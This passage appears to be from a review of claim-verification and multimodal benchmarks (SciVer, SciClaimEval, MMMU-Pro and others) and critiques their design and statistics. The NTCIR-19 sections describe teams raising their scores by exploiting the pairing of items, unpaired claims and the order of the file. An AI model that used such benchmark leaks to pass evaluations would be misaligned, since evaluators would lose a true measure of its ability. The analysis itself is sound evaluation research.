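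Part of this gap comes from the task itself. Models had to return row and column numbers, so GPT-4o may have used the right cells but reported them incorrectly. More than one set of cells can sometimes settle a claim, and two annotators agreed only at an F1 of 78.

### Checking only the most prominent part

A model may also read the evidence but check only part of the claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, a paper from April, argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot detect this. They treat a claim as a set of parts, or constraints, and define two rules for judging it:

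- **Closed-world rule:** accept the claim only if the evidence supports every part. Missing evidence is a reason to reject it.
- **Open-world rule:** reject the claim only if the evidence contradicts it. If evidence is missing, accept it.

The closed-world rule therefore treats "not enough information" as a rejection, while the open-world rule treats it as an acceptance.

The shortcut, which Liu and colleagues call salient-constraint checking, tests only the part of the claim that the evidence addresses most directly, usually the main assertion, which a single sentence or table cell can settle. If C is the set of the claim's parts, E the evidence and c* the most prominent part, the closed-world rule accepts the claim when, for every c in C, some subset of E implies c, whereas the shortcut accepts it when a single piece of E implies c*.

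Suppose a trial reports these average falls in blood pressure:

| Patients | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 points | 4 points |
| Under 60 | 16 points | 4 points |
| 60 and over | 4 points | 4 points |

Four claims about the drug show how the procedures differ. In each one, the average fall is the most prominent part.

| Claim | Shortcut | Closed-world | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 12 points on average, and the drug beat the placebo in patients under 60 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
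| Blood pressure fell by 2 points on average, and the drug beat the placebo in patients under 60 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Blood pressure fell by 12 points on average, and the drug beat the placebo in both age groups | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Blood pressure fell by 12 points on average, and the effect lasted a year | Accept | Reject | Accept |

A model that takes the shortcut on an ordinary refuted claim, such as the one with the 2-point fall, finds the wrong number and rejects the claim. A model that does a full closed-world check also examines the comparison with placebo, but it rejects the claim for the same reason.

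The proof generalises this example. It assumes that every part of a supported claim has support, and that the only error in a refuted claim is in its most prominent part. Both procedures then accept every supported claim and reject every refuted one, so their scores are identical however many items of this kind are added. The claim about both age groups can separate the procedures because its prominent part is true and its error is elsewhere.

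The proof is valid, but real benchmarks don't fully meet its assumptions. Lu and colleagues examined 60 refuted SciTab claims and classed 10% as partially right, so the error may lie outside the most prominent part. In a sample of 100 SciTab claims, checking one took 4.8 steps on average, so a literal version of the shortcut, which requires a single piece of evidence, would also reject many supported claims that a full check would accept.

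### The experiment with harder claims

Liu and colleagues created claims that are true in their most prominent part but contain an error elsewhere. They started with supported claims from NLI4CT, SciTab and SciVer and had GPT-5-mini build a reasoning graph for each. Each graph had five facts taken directly from the evidence, three statements that combined those facts and three conclusions that combined the statements. GPT-5-mini then changed one statement or conclusion and wrote a false claim based on it, leaving the five facts unchanged.

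In one SciVer example, the original claim was that a model beat a baseline by about 0.15 at one noise level in a chart. The false version was that the model had a similar advantage across most noise levels. One author checked all the generated claims and kept 203 for NLI4CT, 200 for SciTab and 180 for SciVer.

The table shows how often eight proprietary models correctly rejected the ordinary refuted claims and the harder ones.

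| Model | NLI4CT: ordinary → harder | SciTab: ordinary → harder | SciVer: ordinary → harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1% → 84.7% | 92.0% → 82.5% | 84.5% → 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% → 76.8% | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1% → 73.4% | 81.0% → 67.0% | 59.2% → 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |
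| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% → 82.3% | 91.5% → 83.5% | 90.6% → 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% → 84.7% | 90.5% → 87.5% | 91.1% → 85.9% |

All 24 scores fell. On SciVer, Gemini 3.0 Flash dropped 26.7 points and GPT-5.4 only 4.8. GPT-5.4 also accepted just 55.9% of SciVer's supported claims, compared with 75.6% for Gemini. A model that rejects so many true claims will also reject many false ones without finding the error.

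The gap remained in larger models. Qwen3-32B, the largest open model tested, rejected 93.6% of the ordinary refuted claims on NLI4CT and 73.4% of the harder ones.

A model that always used the shortcut would accept every harder claim, but Gemini accepted only 39% of those on SciVer, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the shortcut is the models' default procedure is too strong. If Gemini used the shortcut on some claims and checked the rest with its usual accuracy of 87.3%, it would have to use the shortcut about 31% of the time to score 60.6%. The same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-5.4.

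### Are the smaller drops larger than sampling error?

Liu and colleagues put the sampling uncertainty at 3 points for 200 claims and say the drops exceed it. But 3 points is only about one standard error for a single score of 75%. A drop is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). For GPT-5.4 on SciVer, with 200 claims in each group, this comes to 3.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 10.6 points to a gain of 1.0.

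By this calculation, 8 of the 24 drops are within sampling error, including all three for GPT-5.4. Two others are only just outside it. Gemini's drop on SciVer is well outside it, with an interval from 18.5 to 34.9 points.

The small drops are more convincing when averaged. GPT-5.4's average drop over the three benchmarks is 4.1 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.3, so its accuracy probably does fall, but it is unclear how much. This calculation assumes that every label is correct. On 200 claims, a drop of 2 points is four claims, so a few labeling mistakes could produce it.

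### Supplying the intermediate reasoning

A model might miss the error because it overlooks the relevant facts or because it fails to combine them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models different amounts of the reasoning graph along with the original evidence.

Listing the basic facts didn't consistently help. Adding statements that combined them raised accuracy somewhat, and adding the conclusions brought it close to 100% on NLI4CT and SciTab. Liu and colleagues infer that the models can find the facts but have trouble combining them.

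The near-perfect scores are weak evidence for this explanation, because the full graph includes the true version of the statement or conclusion that GPT-5-mini had changed, and a model only has to notice that the claim differs from it. The SciVer results don't fit the explanation well either. Although SciVer had some of the largest drops, adding the basic facts lowered accuracy there, and the full graph only restored it to its starting level.

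### Does a shared curve show equal ability?

Any model can reject more false claims by becoming stricter, but it will then usually reject more true ones too. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of true claims that a model accepts (vertical axis) against the share of false claims that it accepts (horizontal axis). Changing only how strict a model is moves it along its curve, between the top right, where it accepts every claim, and the bottom left, where it rejects every claim. A model that is better at telling true claims from false ones has a curve closer to the top left.

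Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash with its usual prompt and four others. One described the open-world rules and another the closed-world rules. The other two did the same but also told the model to split the claim into parts first. The five results formed a smooth curve, with the open-world prompts making Gemini more lenient than the usual prompt and the closed-world prompts making it stricter. Even the strictest prompt didn't make Gemini as accurate on the harder claims as it was on the ordinary ones. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on similar examples also made it reject more claims without improving its reasoning.

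Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the same curve as Gemini, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the gap between model families comes from how strict the models are, not from their reasoning ability. Strictness may well explain most of the difference between these two models. But Claude contributed only one data point, and with about 200 claims it could be off by 5 or 6 percentage points. Two models can also have the same error rates while failing on different claims, so sharing a curve doesn't show that they reason equally well.

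The conclusion also doesn't hold for all the models. On NLI4CT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 75.7% of the supported claims and 13.8% of the harder false ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer supported claims (71.3%) and more false ones (26.6%). A difference in strictness can't explain why GPT-4o-mini did worse on both measures. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both measures in all three benchmarks, though some differences are tiny.

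### Could the harder claims simply be harder?

Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The new claims tend to be longer, so they rewrote 50 ordinary refuted claims from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style, and accuracy barely changed. They also had Gemini rephrase some of GPT-5-mini's claims, in case GPT-5-mini was better or worse at judging its own style. The effects had no consistent direction.

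Another result also suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. On average, models accepted true claims with the new, more complex structure more often than ordinary supported claims. If the structure were just more confusing, they should have made more mistakes on these true claims too. The structure seems to make models more willing to accept a claim, whether or not it is true. That fits the shortcut, but also a general tendency to trust claims that sound plausible.

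Still, the harder claims differ from the ordinary ones in other ways besides where the error is. Checking the claim about most noise levels means reading many points on a chart instead of two, and deciding what counts as a similar advantage. A model could try to check every part of the claim and still get it wrong. Some claims can also be checked without combining evidence. In an NLI4CT example, the false claim is that women can join a trial regardless of ethnic background, but a single line in the report limits eligibility to Japanese women.

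The models' written reasoning is inconclusive about whether a correct verdict means the whole claim was checked. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how thoroughly it had checked the claim. On the harder NLI4CT claims, Gemini averaged 65 when its verdict was wrong and 91 when it was right. But the scoring rules penalise a response for noticing a gap and accepting the claim anyway, so wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores by design. The scores also agreed only moderately with a human's (a rank correlation of about 0.5). Gemini's average was higher on the harder claims (85) than on the ordinary ones (80), so it didn't generally check the harder claims less thoroughly.

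A fairer test would pair false claims that concern the same evidence and take the same number of steps to check. One claim in each pair would have its error in the most prominent part, and the other would have it in a less prominent part. If accuracy were still lower on the second kind of claim, difficulty would be a much weaker explanation for the drop.

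## Claims checked against tables and figures

Many claims in scientific papers rest on numbers that appear only in a table or a plot. To check such a claim, a model has to find the right row, panel or curve, read it correctly and compare it with the claim. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test this ability. They differ in who wrote the claims, what evidence the model sees and which fields the papers come from.

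### Benchmarks that edit the claim

*SciVer* has 3,000 items about 1,113 computer science papers. Eighteen researchers wrote claims about papers in their own subfields, and half of the items are versions of these claims edited to be false according to the paper. A model receives several hundred words of text from the paper and images of charts and tables. Direct claims depend on one piece of evidence, parallel claims on several separate pieces, and sequential claims on a chain of inferences. Analytical claims also require knowledge of the field.

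OpenAI's o4-mini was the best of 21 models in 2025, with an accuracy of 77.7%. It got 85.0% of the direct claims right, 80.6% of the parallel ones, 77.6% of the sequential ones and 67.6% of the analytical ones. Not every model followed that order. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model, did better on analytical claims (75.6%) than on any other type. The prompt's instruction to reject a claim if anything was missing or ambiguous may have contributed to o4-mini's lower score on analytical claims, which depend partly on knowledge that isn't in the evidence.

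Finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty. When GPT-4o-mini received only the passages, charts and tables that annotators had marked as relevant, its accuracy on the validation set rose from 63.8% to 73.3%.

For *MuSciClaims*, Lal, Bandham and colleagues (2025) took true claims from physics, chemistry and biology journal articles and edited them by hand to contradict the articles' figures. Each item comes with one figure, often with several panels. The best model had an F1 of 0.72, and most scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Models leaned towards answering "supported" and often failed to find the relevant part of the figure.

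*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is far larger, with 469,264 claims from 16 fields, because language models did most of the writing. A model was given each figure, its caption and a paragraph citing it, and extracted a claim. For the medical claims, the paper defines seven kinds of edit. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right on 85.8% of claims when the edit changed a normal finding to an abnormal one or the reverse, 61.6% when it moved a finding to a neighbouring part of the body, and 48.2% when it reversed a comparison.

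The medical labels are less certain than the others. Two experts who judged the same items without seeing the labels agreed on 79.6% of the general science claims but only 65.4% of the medical ones. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. When experts saw the labels, they endorsed 84.9% of the medical ones. Ansari and colleagues attribute the increase to the easier task, but the experts may also have deferred to the labels.

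Not every model needed the images. Hiding them lowered Qwen's macro-F1 on the medical claims only slightly, from 70.4 to 68.1, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 73.0 to 56.4.

### Altering the evidence instead

*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) altered the tables and figures rather than the claims, to avoid clues in the claims' wording. The table compares the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Who wrote the true claims | How claims become false | Evidence shown | Fields |
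|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciVer | 3,000 | Recruited experts | Experts edit the claim | Text, charts and tables | Computer science |
| MuSciClaims | 1,515 | The papers' authors | Researchers edit the claim | One figure | Physics, chemistry, biology |
| M2-Verify | 469,264 | Language models, from the papers | Language models edit the claim | One figure and its caption | Medicine and general science |
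| SciClaimEval | 1,664 | The papers' authors | Annotators edit the evidence | One table or figure and its caption | Machine learning, language processing, medicine |

SciClaimEval's claims are sentences from 180 published papers, taken from paragraphs that mention a table or figure. Eleven annotators, all graduate students or researchers, checked whether the table or figure supported each claim. They set aside claims with subjective terms such as "competitive". If the table or figure clearly supported the claim, an annotator then changed it so that it no longer did.

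Suppose a table shows method A with 91% accuracy and method B with 88%, and the paper says that A beats B. An annotator can make the table contradict this claim by changing A's accuracy to 85% or swapping the two row names. In a line graph, flipping the plot turns a rising curve into a falling one, and swapping the legend labels gives each curve the other's name. Annotators also swapped category labels, exchanged graphs within a paper, changed the heights of bars and added fake data points.

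The most common edits were a changed cell value in tables (309 pairs) and a swapped legend in figures (103 pairs). For 88 claims, the annotators found no edit that was both logical and challenging, so those claims appear only with their original evidence.

Ho and colleagues call both the supported and the refuted claims authentic, which is true of the sentences, but annotators created the mismatches. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports real mismatches in two published papers, where a sentence gives numbers that the paper's own table contradicts. Both papers' authors confirmed the mistake. Nobody yet knows how common such errors are, or whether they resemble the annotators' edits.

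### What pair accuracy measures

Each claim appears once with its original evidence and once with an altered copy. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gets both verdicts right. A model that always answers "supported" gets half of the verdicts right but has a pair accuracy of 0%. Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25% on average.

Pair accuracy also shows whether a model responds to the change. A model that cannot distinguish the two versions accepts each with the same probability p. If its two verdicts are independent, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

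Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, ran open models ten times on each item. InternVL3-2B accepted claims almost as often with the altered evidence (81%) as with the original (84%), and its pair accuracy was 4%. The much larger Gemma-4-31B accepted 32% of claims with the altered evidence and 92% with the original, and its pair accuracy was 61%. The wording of the claim mattered much less than the evidence did. Inserting a cautious word such as "approximately" made models slightly more likely to accept a claim with either version of the evidence, but had little effect on accuracy.

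### Results by type of evidence

In the original tests, every model did better on tables than on figures. On the development set, which researchers use while building their systems, o4-mini had a pair accuracy of 72.5% on tables and 59.5% on figures. On the test set, its scores were 65.6% and 53.3%.

The gap had narrowed a lot by the summer of 2026. *SciTrue* reports that Claude Fable 5 judged 87.1% of individual table items and 85.3% of figure items correctly. These scores are close to the human baseline of 88 to 90 macro-F1, which comes from only 80 items. The comparison between tables and figures is slightly uneven because the model also received the contents of the tables as text.

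Pair accuracy also depends on the kind of edit. The table shows pair accuracy on the development set for o4-mini, which judged each item alone, and for a combination of three models that used the fact that items come in pairs.

| Edit | Pairs | o4-mini, items judged alone | Three models, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cell values | 183 | 73.2% | 96.7% |
| Swapped rows or columns | 53 | 69.8% | 92.5% |
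| Swapped legend | 63 | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| Flipped graph | 20 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| Swapped categories | 23 | 52.2% | 80.4% |
| Swapped graphs | 10 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Some of these groups are too small to rank. With only 10 pairs of swapped graphs, one pair changes the score by 10 points.

One published breakdown is misleading. Ho and colleagues report "very low scores" on claims that have no altered copy, including a macro-F1 of 43.1 for o4-mini on 33 figure items, and suggest that these claims are especially hard. But all of these items are labeled "supported", so a single wrong answer gives the "refuted" label an F1 of 0, which halves the average. A model that answers 25 of the 33 correctly, or 76%, gets a macro-F1 of 43.1.

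### The NTCIR-19 contest

SciClaimEval became a contest at NTCIR-19, the 2026 round of a Japanese programme of shared evaluations. Fourteen teams submitted 177 sets of answers. In the main task, a system received a claim with one table or figure and had to answer "supported" or "refuted". In the second task, it received both versions of the evidence and had to choose the one that supported the claim. The official ranking for the main task used pair accuracy on images. These are some of the results from the *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*:

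| Team | Used the pairing | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | Yes | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Bonn-Juelich Informatics | Yes | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Black Socks | Yes | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Denso IT Laboratory | Yes | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| VerifyAI | No | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| Organisers' baseline | No | 79.4% | 61.1% |

Each claim came in two versions, one supported and one refuted. All six top-ranked systems exploited this, which the rules didn't forbid. The best system that judged each item on its own, TakasuLab's, had a pair accuracy 24.3 points below the winners'.

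Denso ranked above TakasuLab, although it was about 12 points less accurate on individual items. If a system always gives the two versions in a pair opposite labels, it gets both right or both wrong, so its pair accuracy is about the same as its accuracy on individual items. A system that judges each item separately often gets only one of the two right, which counts towards accuracy but not pair accuracy.

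This pattern can show that a system used pairing. The organisers relied on the teams' descriptions to identify such systems, and did not mark the entry from another team, SEBIS TUM, as one of them. But its accuracy was 72.7% and its pair accuracy was 72.9%, which would be very unlikely if it had judged every item separately.

### How the pairing raised the scores

The organisers had removed the test-set field that linked the two versions of a claim, but both versions still used the same sentence. *SciTrue* paired items with identical claims, which recovered all 352 pairs on the development set. A model scored each item separately from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supported the claim. A program then labeled the higher-scoring item in each pair "supported" and the other "refuted".

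Suppose a model gives the original figure a score of 0.9 and the altered one 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.5 for "supported", the model accepts both and gets the pair wrong. Under the pairing rule, both labels are right, even though the altered figure's score still indicates that it probably supports the claim.

Claude Fable 5 had a pair accuracy of 74.4% on the development set when it judged each item alone, and 95.7% with the pairing rule. On the official test, it scored about 98% with the rule. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule raised the development score from 70.2% to 96.0%. In the development runs, Fable 5 was given the table contents as text when it judged items alone, but only images when it used the rule. Extra text is more likely to help than to hurt, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gain.

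Part of the gain comes from a higher chance level. Two independent guesses are both right 25% of the time, but once a program forces the two labels to differ, a random guess gets both right 50% of the time. After correction for chance, Fable 5's score still rises, from (0.744 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.66 without pairing to (0.957 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.91 with pairing.

Without pairing, the team's three-model combination labeled both versions correctly in 253 of the 352 development pairs. It gave both versions the same label in 96 pairs and reversed the labels in the other 3. The pairing rule fixed 80 of the 96. Assigning the two opposite labels at random would have fixed about 48, so more than half of the gain from pairing required no information about the evidence.

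In most of the 96 pairs, the models gave the original evidence a higher score, but both scores fell on the same side of the cutoff. Moving the cutoff for all claims at once raised pair accuracy by at most half a point. The right cutoff evidently varies from claim to claim, perhaps because some claims are vaguer than others, and the system needs the second version of the evidence to find it.

A reviewer checking a paper has only one version of each figure. Even with an earlier draft, they wouldn't know that exactly one of the two versions supports the claim. The 98% score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do for a reviewer, while the 74.4% score at least comes from the task a reviewer faces. The Bonn-Juelich team reported a higher score than 74.4% without pairing, 82.7% on the development set, compared with 94.3% with pairing. But its contest entries involved some human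 review, so the 82.7% may not be fully automatic either.

The organisers acknowledged that they had overlooked this flaw, and they plan to remove access to the pairing in the next edition. Deleting a field won't be enough, because the repeated claims would still reveal the pairs. The organisers could instead run the submitted systems themselves, showing them one item at a time with no memory of earlier items, and calculate pair accuracy afterwards.

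Being unpaired also revealed a claim's label. Any claim that appeared only once had no altered copy, so the *SciTrue* team labeled all 43 of these in the development set "supported". This raises ordinary accuracy but doesn't affect pair accuracy.

### Labels in the file order

The development file always listed the supported version of a claim just before the refuted one, so any method that favours the first item in a pair would gain accuracy without using the evidence.

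The *SciTrue* team showed Claude Opus 4.8 both versions of the evidence for pairs with close scores and found that it tended to choose whichever image came first. The method seemed to reach a pair accuracy of 96.9%, but the model was right 97% of the time when the supporting image came first and 82% when it came second. The same bias affected almost every entry in the contest's second task. A safer method is to ask about each pair in both orders and accept the answer only if it stays the same.

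The pairing program's pair accuracy was 94.9% when it broke ties by choosing the first item, compared with 93.5% when it ignored the order of the items. The team used the lower figure as its main result and submitted the method that benefited from the order as a separate, labeled entry.

The team first measured a pair accuracy of 99.4% for Fable 5. Inspection showed that the predictions had been made using the hidden pairing field and that failed requests to the model had been recorded as low-confidence answers. The corrected score was the 74.4% given above.

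### Can a model detect a swapped legend?

The team also examined about 28 pairs that an earlier version of its system got wrong. It concluded that most involved swapped legends or category labels that no model could detect from the image, that others were pairs with wrong labels, and that only a smaller group were real mistakes by the models. If so, SciClaimEval scores would understate what the models can do, and little would be left to improve.

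Swapping the labels in a chart's legend leaves the chart consistent. If the green curve is now labeled "Mistral", no one can tell from the image that the label was changed. The model doesn't have to detect the swap, because its task is only to decide whether the chart as shown supports the claim.

Suppose a chart shows methods A, B and C with final accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and an annotator swaps the names A and B in the legend.

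| Claim | Original chart | After the swap | Correct label after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | True | False | Refuted |
| A and B differ by 10 points | True | True | Supported |
| Both A and B beat C | True | True | Supported |
| A beats C | True | True | Supported |

A claim about two names in a chart can be written as a condition c(a, b) on their values. The swap refutes the claim if c(a, b) is true and c(b, a) is false, and a model can then find the contradiction by matching the names to the curves. If c(b, a) is also true, the altered chart still supports the claim and the label "refuted" is wrong. *SciTrue* describes the undetectable swaps as valid refutations with correct labels, but any contradiction between the altered chart and the claim would be visible in the chart.

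A chart may not be enough to settle a claim. Readers may need the surrounding text to identify which curve is "our method", or two lines may have colours too similar to tell apart. The best answer would then be "not enough information", but SciClaimEval has no such label.

The results show that models can detect many legend swaps. If the two versions were indistinguishable, a model that judged each item separately would have a pair accuracy of at most about 25%, but o4-mini reached 63.5% on the 63 pairs with swapped legends in the development set. With the pairing rule, the limit would be about 50%, but the team's three-model system reached 88.9%, or 56 of the 63 pairs. Some of the remaining swaps may be impossible to judge.

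*SciLens* offers more direct evidence that models can improve on these items. Its system, which never uses the paired item, has a model match each legend entry to its curve before judging the claim. With Qwen3-VL-30B, pair accuracy on swapped legends rose from 39.7% with an ordinary prompt to 54.0% with the system. The gain is only about nine pairs, and the system also changed other steps, so the result is suggestive. Accuracy on swapped categories improved much less, from 39.1% to 43.5%.

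*SciTrue* presents a radar chart as an example of an undetectable swap, in which an annotator exchanged the names of two datasets and of two axes. All three models gave the original and altered charts the same label. This doesn't prove that the task was impossible, because the models may have failed to match the new names to the data. Checking whether the claim still holds for the altered chart would settle the question.

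The team's evidence of wrong labels is stronger. In one pair, the only edit made a p-value more significant without changing the direction of the effect, so the claim still held but was labelled "refuted". The organisers confirmed the three clearest cases that the team sent them. After feedback from participants and further checks, they cut the dataset from 1,664 items to 1,633. The team's development scores predate this correction.

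Detecting alterations is a different task from judging a claim, and the two can conflict. The team built a checker that compares an image with the text of the paper. In one case, it found that a table cell contained 80.52% while the text gave 85.52%. A reviewer would want to know about that mismatch, but every altered image on SciClaimEval is labelled "refuted", so a system that detects an alteration can infer the label without checking the claim. For the altered p-value, such a system would be marked right for answering "refuted", while a model that correctly read the figure and accepted the claim would be marked wrong.

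## When a question needs both its image and its text

Multimodal reasoning means combining information from an image and from text to work out an answer when neither is enough alone. Judging a claim against a chart is an example, because the claim specifies a comparison and the chart contains the values. Most multimodal benchmarks instead use exam-style questions, many of which a model can answer from the image or the text alone.

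Image questions also call on abilities simpler than reasoning: reading printed text in an image, recognising an object and recalling a fact. *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics question that requires reasoning as well. A diagram contains several electric charges, and the model must give the direction of the net force. It has to recall that like charges repel and locate the charges, then work out how the forces combine in that arrangement. GPT-4o recalled the rule but got the direction of the repulsion wrong.

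### One map, three questions

Suppose a model receives a map of the United States with Nebraska shaded. The questions below extend an example from Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*

| Question | Options | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Nebraska? | Lincoln, Omaha, Topeka, Wichita | The text |
| What is the capital of the shaded state? | Lincoln, Topeka, Boise, Austin | The image and the options |
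| What is the capital of the shaded state? | Lincoln, Omaha, Topeka, Wichita | The image and the question |

Anyone who knows American geography can answer the first question without the map. For the second, they need the map but not the question, because Lincoln is the only option in the shaded state. The third requires both. The question rules out Omaha and Wichita, which aren't capitals, and the map rules out Topeka and Wichita, which are in Kansas. With only the question or only the map, they would have to guess between two cities.

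Even the third question requires little reasoning, because once the model has recognised the state and recalled its cities, combining the two is trivial. A question that needs both its image and its text may therefore still be a poor test of reasoning.

### How researchers built MMMU

MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, became a standard test for models that accept images. To build it, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) first chose 30 college subjects in which images commonly carry useful information. They left out law and linguistics because suitable questions were too hard to find. About 50 students then gathered 13,000 questions from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote some themselves. To limit contamination, the researchers told the students to prefer questions whose answers were not printed alongside.

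After removing duplicates and the easiest tenth, the researchers had 11,550 questions, 94% of them multiple choice. They published the answers to the 900 validation questions and at first kept the answers to the 10,500 test questions private.

Yue and colleagues state that MMMU measures perception, knowledge and reasoning, so it tests more than multimodal reasoning. Their analysis of 150 errors by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, supports this. Annotators attributed 35% of the errors to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

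GPT-4V answered 55.7% of the test questions correctly. GPT-4 got 33.8% from the text alone, compared with 25.8% for always choosing the most frequent option in each subject, so some questions evidently didn't need their images.

### The three changes in MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, tried to fix this in three steps.

1. **Removing questions that text-only models answered.** Four open models attempted every question ten times without the image. If at least three of them were right more than five times, the researchers dropped the question. One such question was about which group gave most support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". Llama 3 70B knew that the Grange was a farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers". In another, the model had to label the stages of a viral infection in a diagram, and it guessed correctly that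 the labels A to E followed the usual order. The researchers then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions.

2. **Raising the options from four to ten.** GPT-4o wrote extra options, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people checked the results in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with a weak connection to their image, which left 1,730. Random guessing now gets 12.8%, down from 24.9%. (It isn't 10% because some questions have fewer options.)

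3. **Placing the question inside the image.** Annotators displayed each question on a screen with its picture and took a screenshot or photo, varying the fonts and backgrounds. The model receives only that one image.

The official score is the average of the ten-option version and the version with the question inside the image. At release, scores were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU's validation set. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest drops, along with GPT-4o.

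| Model | MMMU | After filtering, 4 options | 10 options | Question inside image | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% | 25.0% |

The filter was lenient, since it kept a question even if two of the four models always answered it without the image. Filtering accounts for only about 4 points of GPT-4o's drop. The extra options lowered its score by another 10.7 points, partly because guesses were less likely to be right. After correction for chance, the score falls from 0.53 to 0.47.

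The third step makes the test harder without making the questions depend more on both inputs. If a question's wording gives away the answer, it still does so inside an image. The step only adds the need to read text in an image, which strong models could already do in 2024. GPT-4o's transcriptions were 92.3% similar to the original text, and telling it to transcribe the question first barely changed its accuracy (49.7% against 49.4%). LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B transcribed almost as well, at about 88%, but scored 24.0% and 38.0%, so reading well was not enough. For a model that reads poorly, such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose transcriptions were only 36.6% similar, a low score may be weak evidence of poor reasoning.

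### Scores in late 2026

The best models have since closed most of the gap to 100%. On the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 90.64% as of 1 September 2026. Vals AI now considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models. The top 11 models are within 2.5 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so their exact order means little.

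The 90.64% score is not comparable with the official 2024 scores because Vals AI used the four-option format. Its GPT-4o score of 64.0% is close to the 64.7% for four options in the table above and far from the official 51.9%. In the four-option format, the best score rose from about 65% to 91%.

Later models have not changed the record much. The *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, gives 89% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon and 88% for Gemini 4 Argon. The two evaluators may not use the same format, so these scores don't show that the newer models are worse than Claude Fable 5.1.

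Models still have plenty of room to improve on two tests from November 2026. One of them, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), has 161 questions about scientific images and lets models use code and image inspection tools. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, the share of questions it answered correctly in all three attempts. This measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a model gets no credit for a question it answers correctly only twice.

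Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark contains 200 private work tasks based on files such as engineering schematics and clinical scans. A model must produce a report, spreadsheet or other deliverable, which another model grades against about 70 criteria. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%. The score counts only the criteria chosen to separate strong models. It also depends on planning and writing documents, so the missing 43% can't all be attributed to weak multimodal reasoning.

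### What MMStar, EMMA and CharXiv test

MMStar, from Chen and colleagues, contains 1,500 questions selected from existing benchmarks. The researchers discarded any question that more than two of eight text-only models answered correctly, then checked the rest by hand. This filter is stricter than MMMU-Pro's. The questions cover general perception as well as science and mathematics. When MMStar was released, GPT-4V had the best score, 57.1%.

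EMMA, from Hao and colleagues, has 2,788 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. For questions taken from older benchmarks, GPT-4o first wrote a caption for each image. Three models then attempted each question ten times using the text and the caption, and the researchers dropped any question that at least one model answered correctly five or more times. They dropped one that asked whether a function is odd or even, with the formula printed in the image, because a model that has read the formula needs only algebra to answer. MMMU-Pro's filter would keep that question, since no one can answer it from the text alone.

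The function question needs both inputs by the definition at the start of this section, but Hao and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the model to keep going back to the image while it reasons. Only 80 existing physics questions from three benchmarks, including MMMU, and 20 chemistry questions from two met this standard. Some of the discarded questions may have been good, because a model that guesses and sticks to its guess will be right on a quarter of four-option questions. The researchers created or collected 1,796 more. On a balanced subset of 400 questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 45.75% in January 2025, against 77.75% for human experts.

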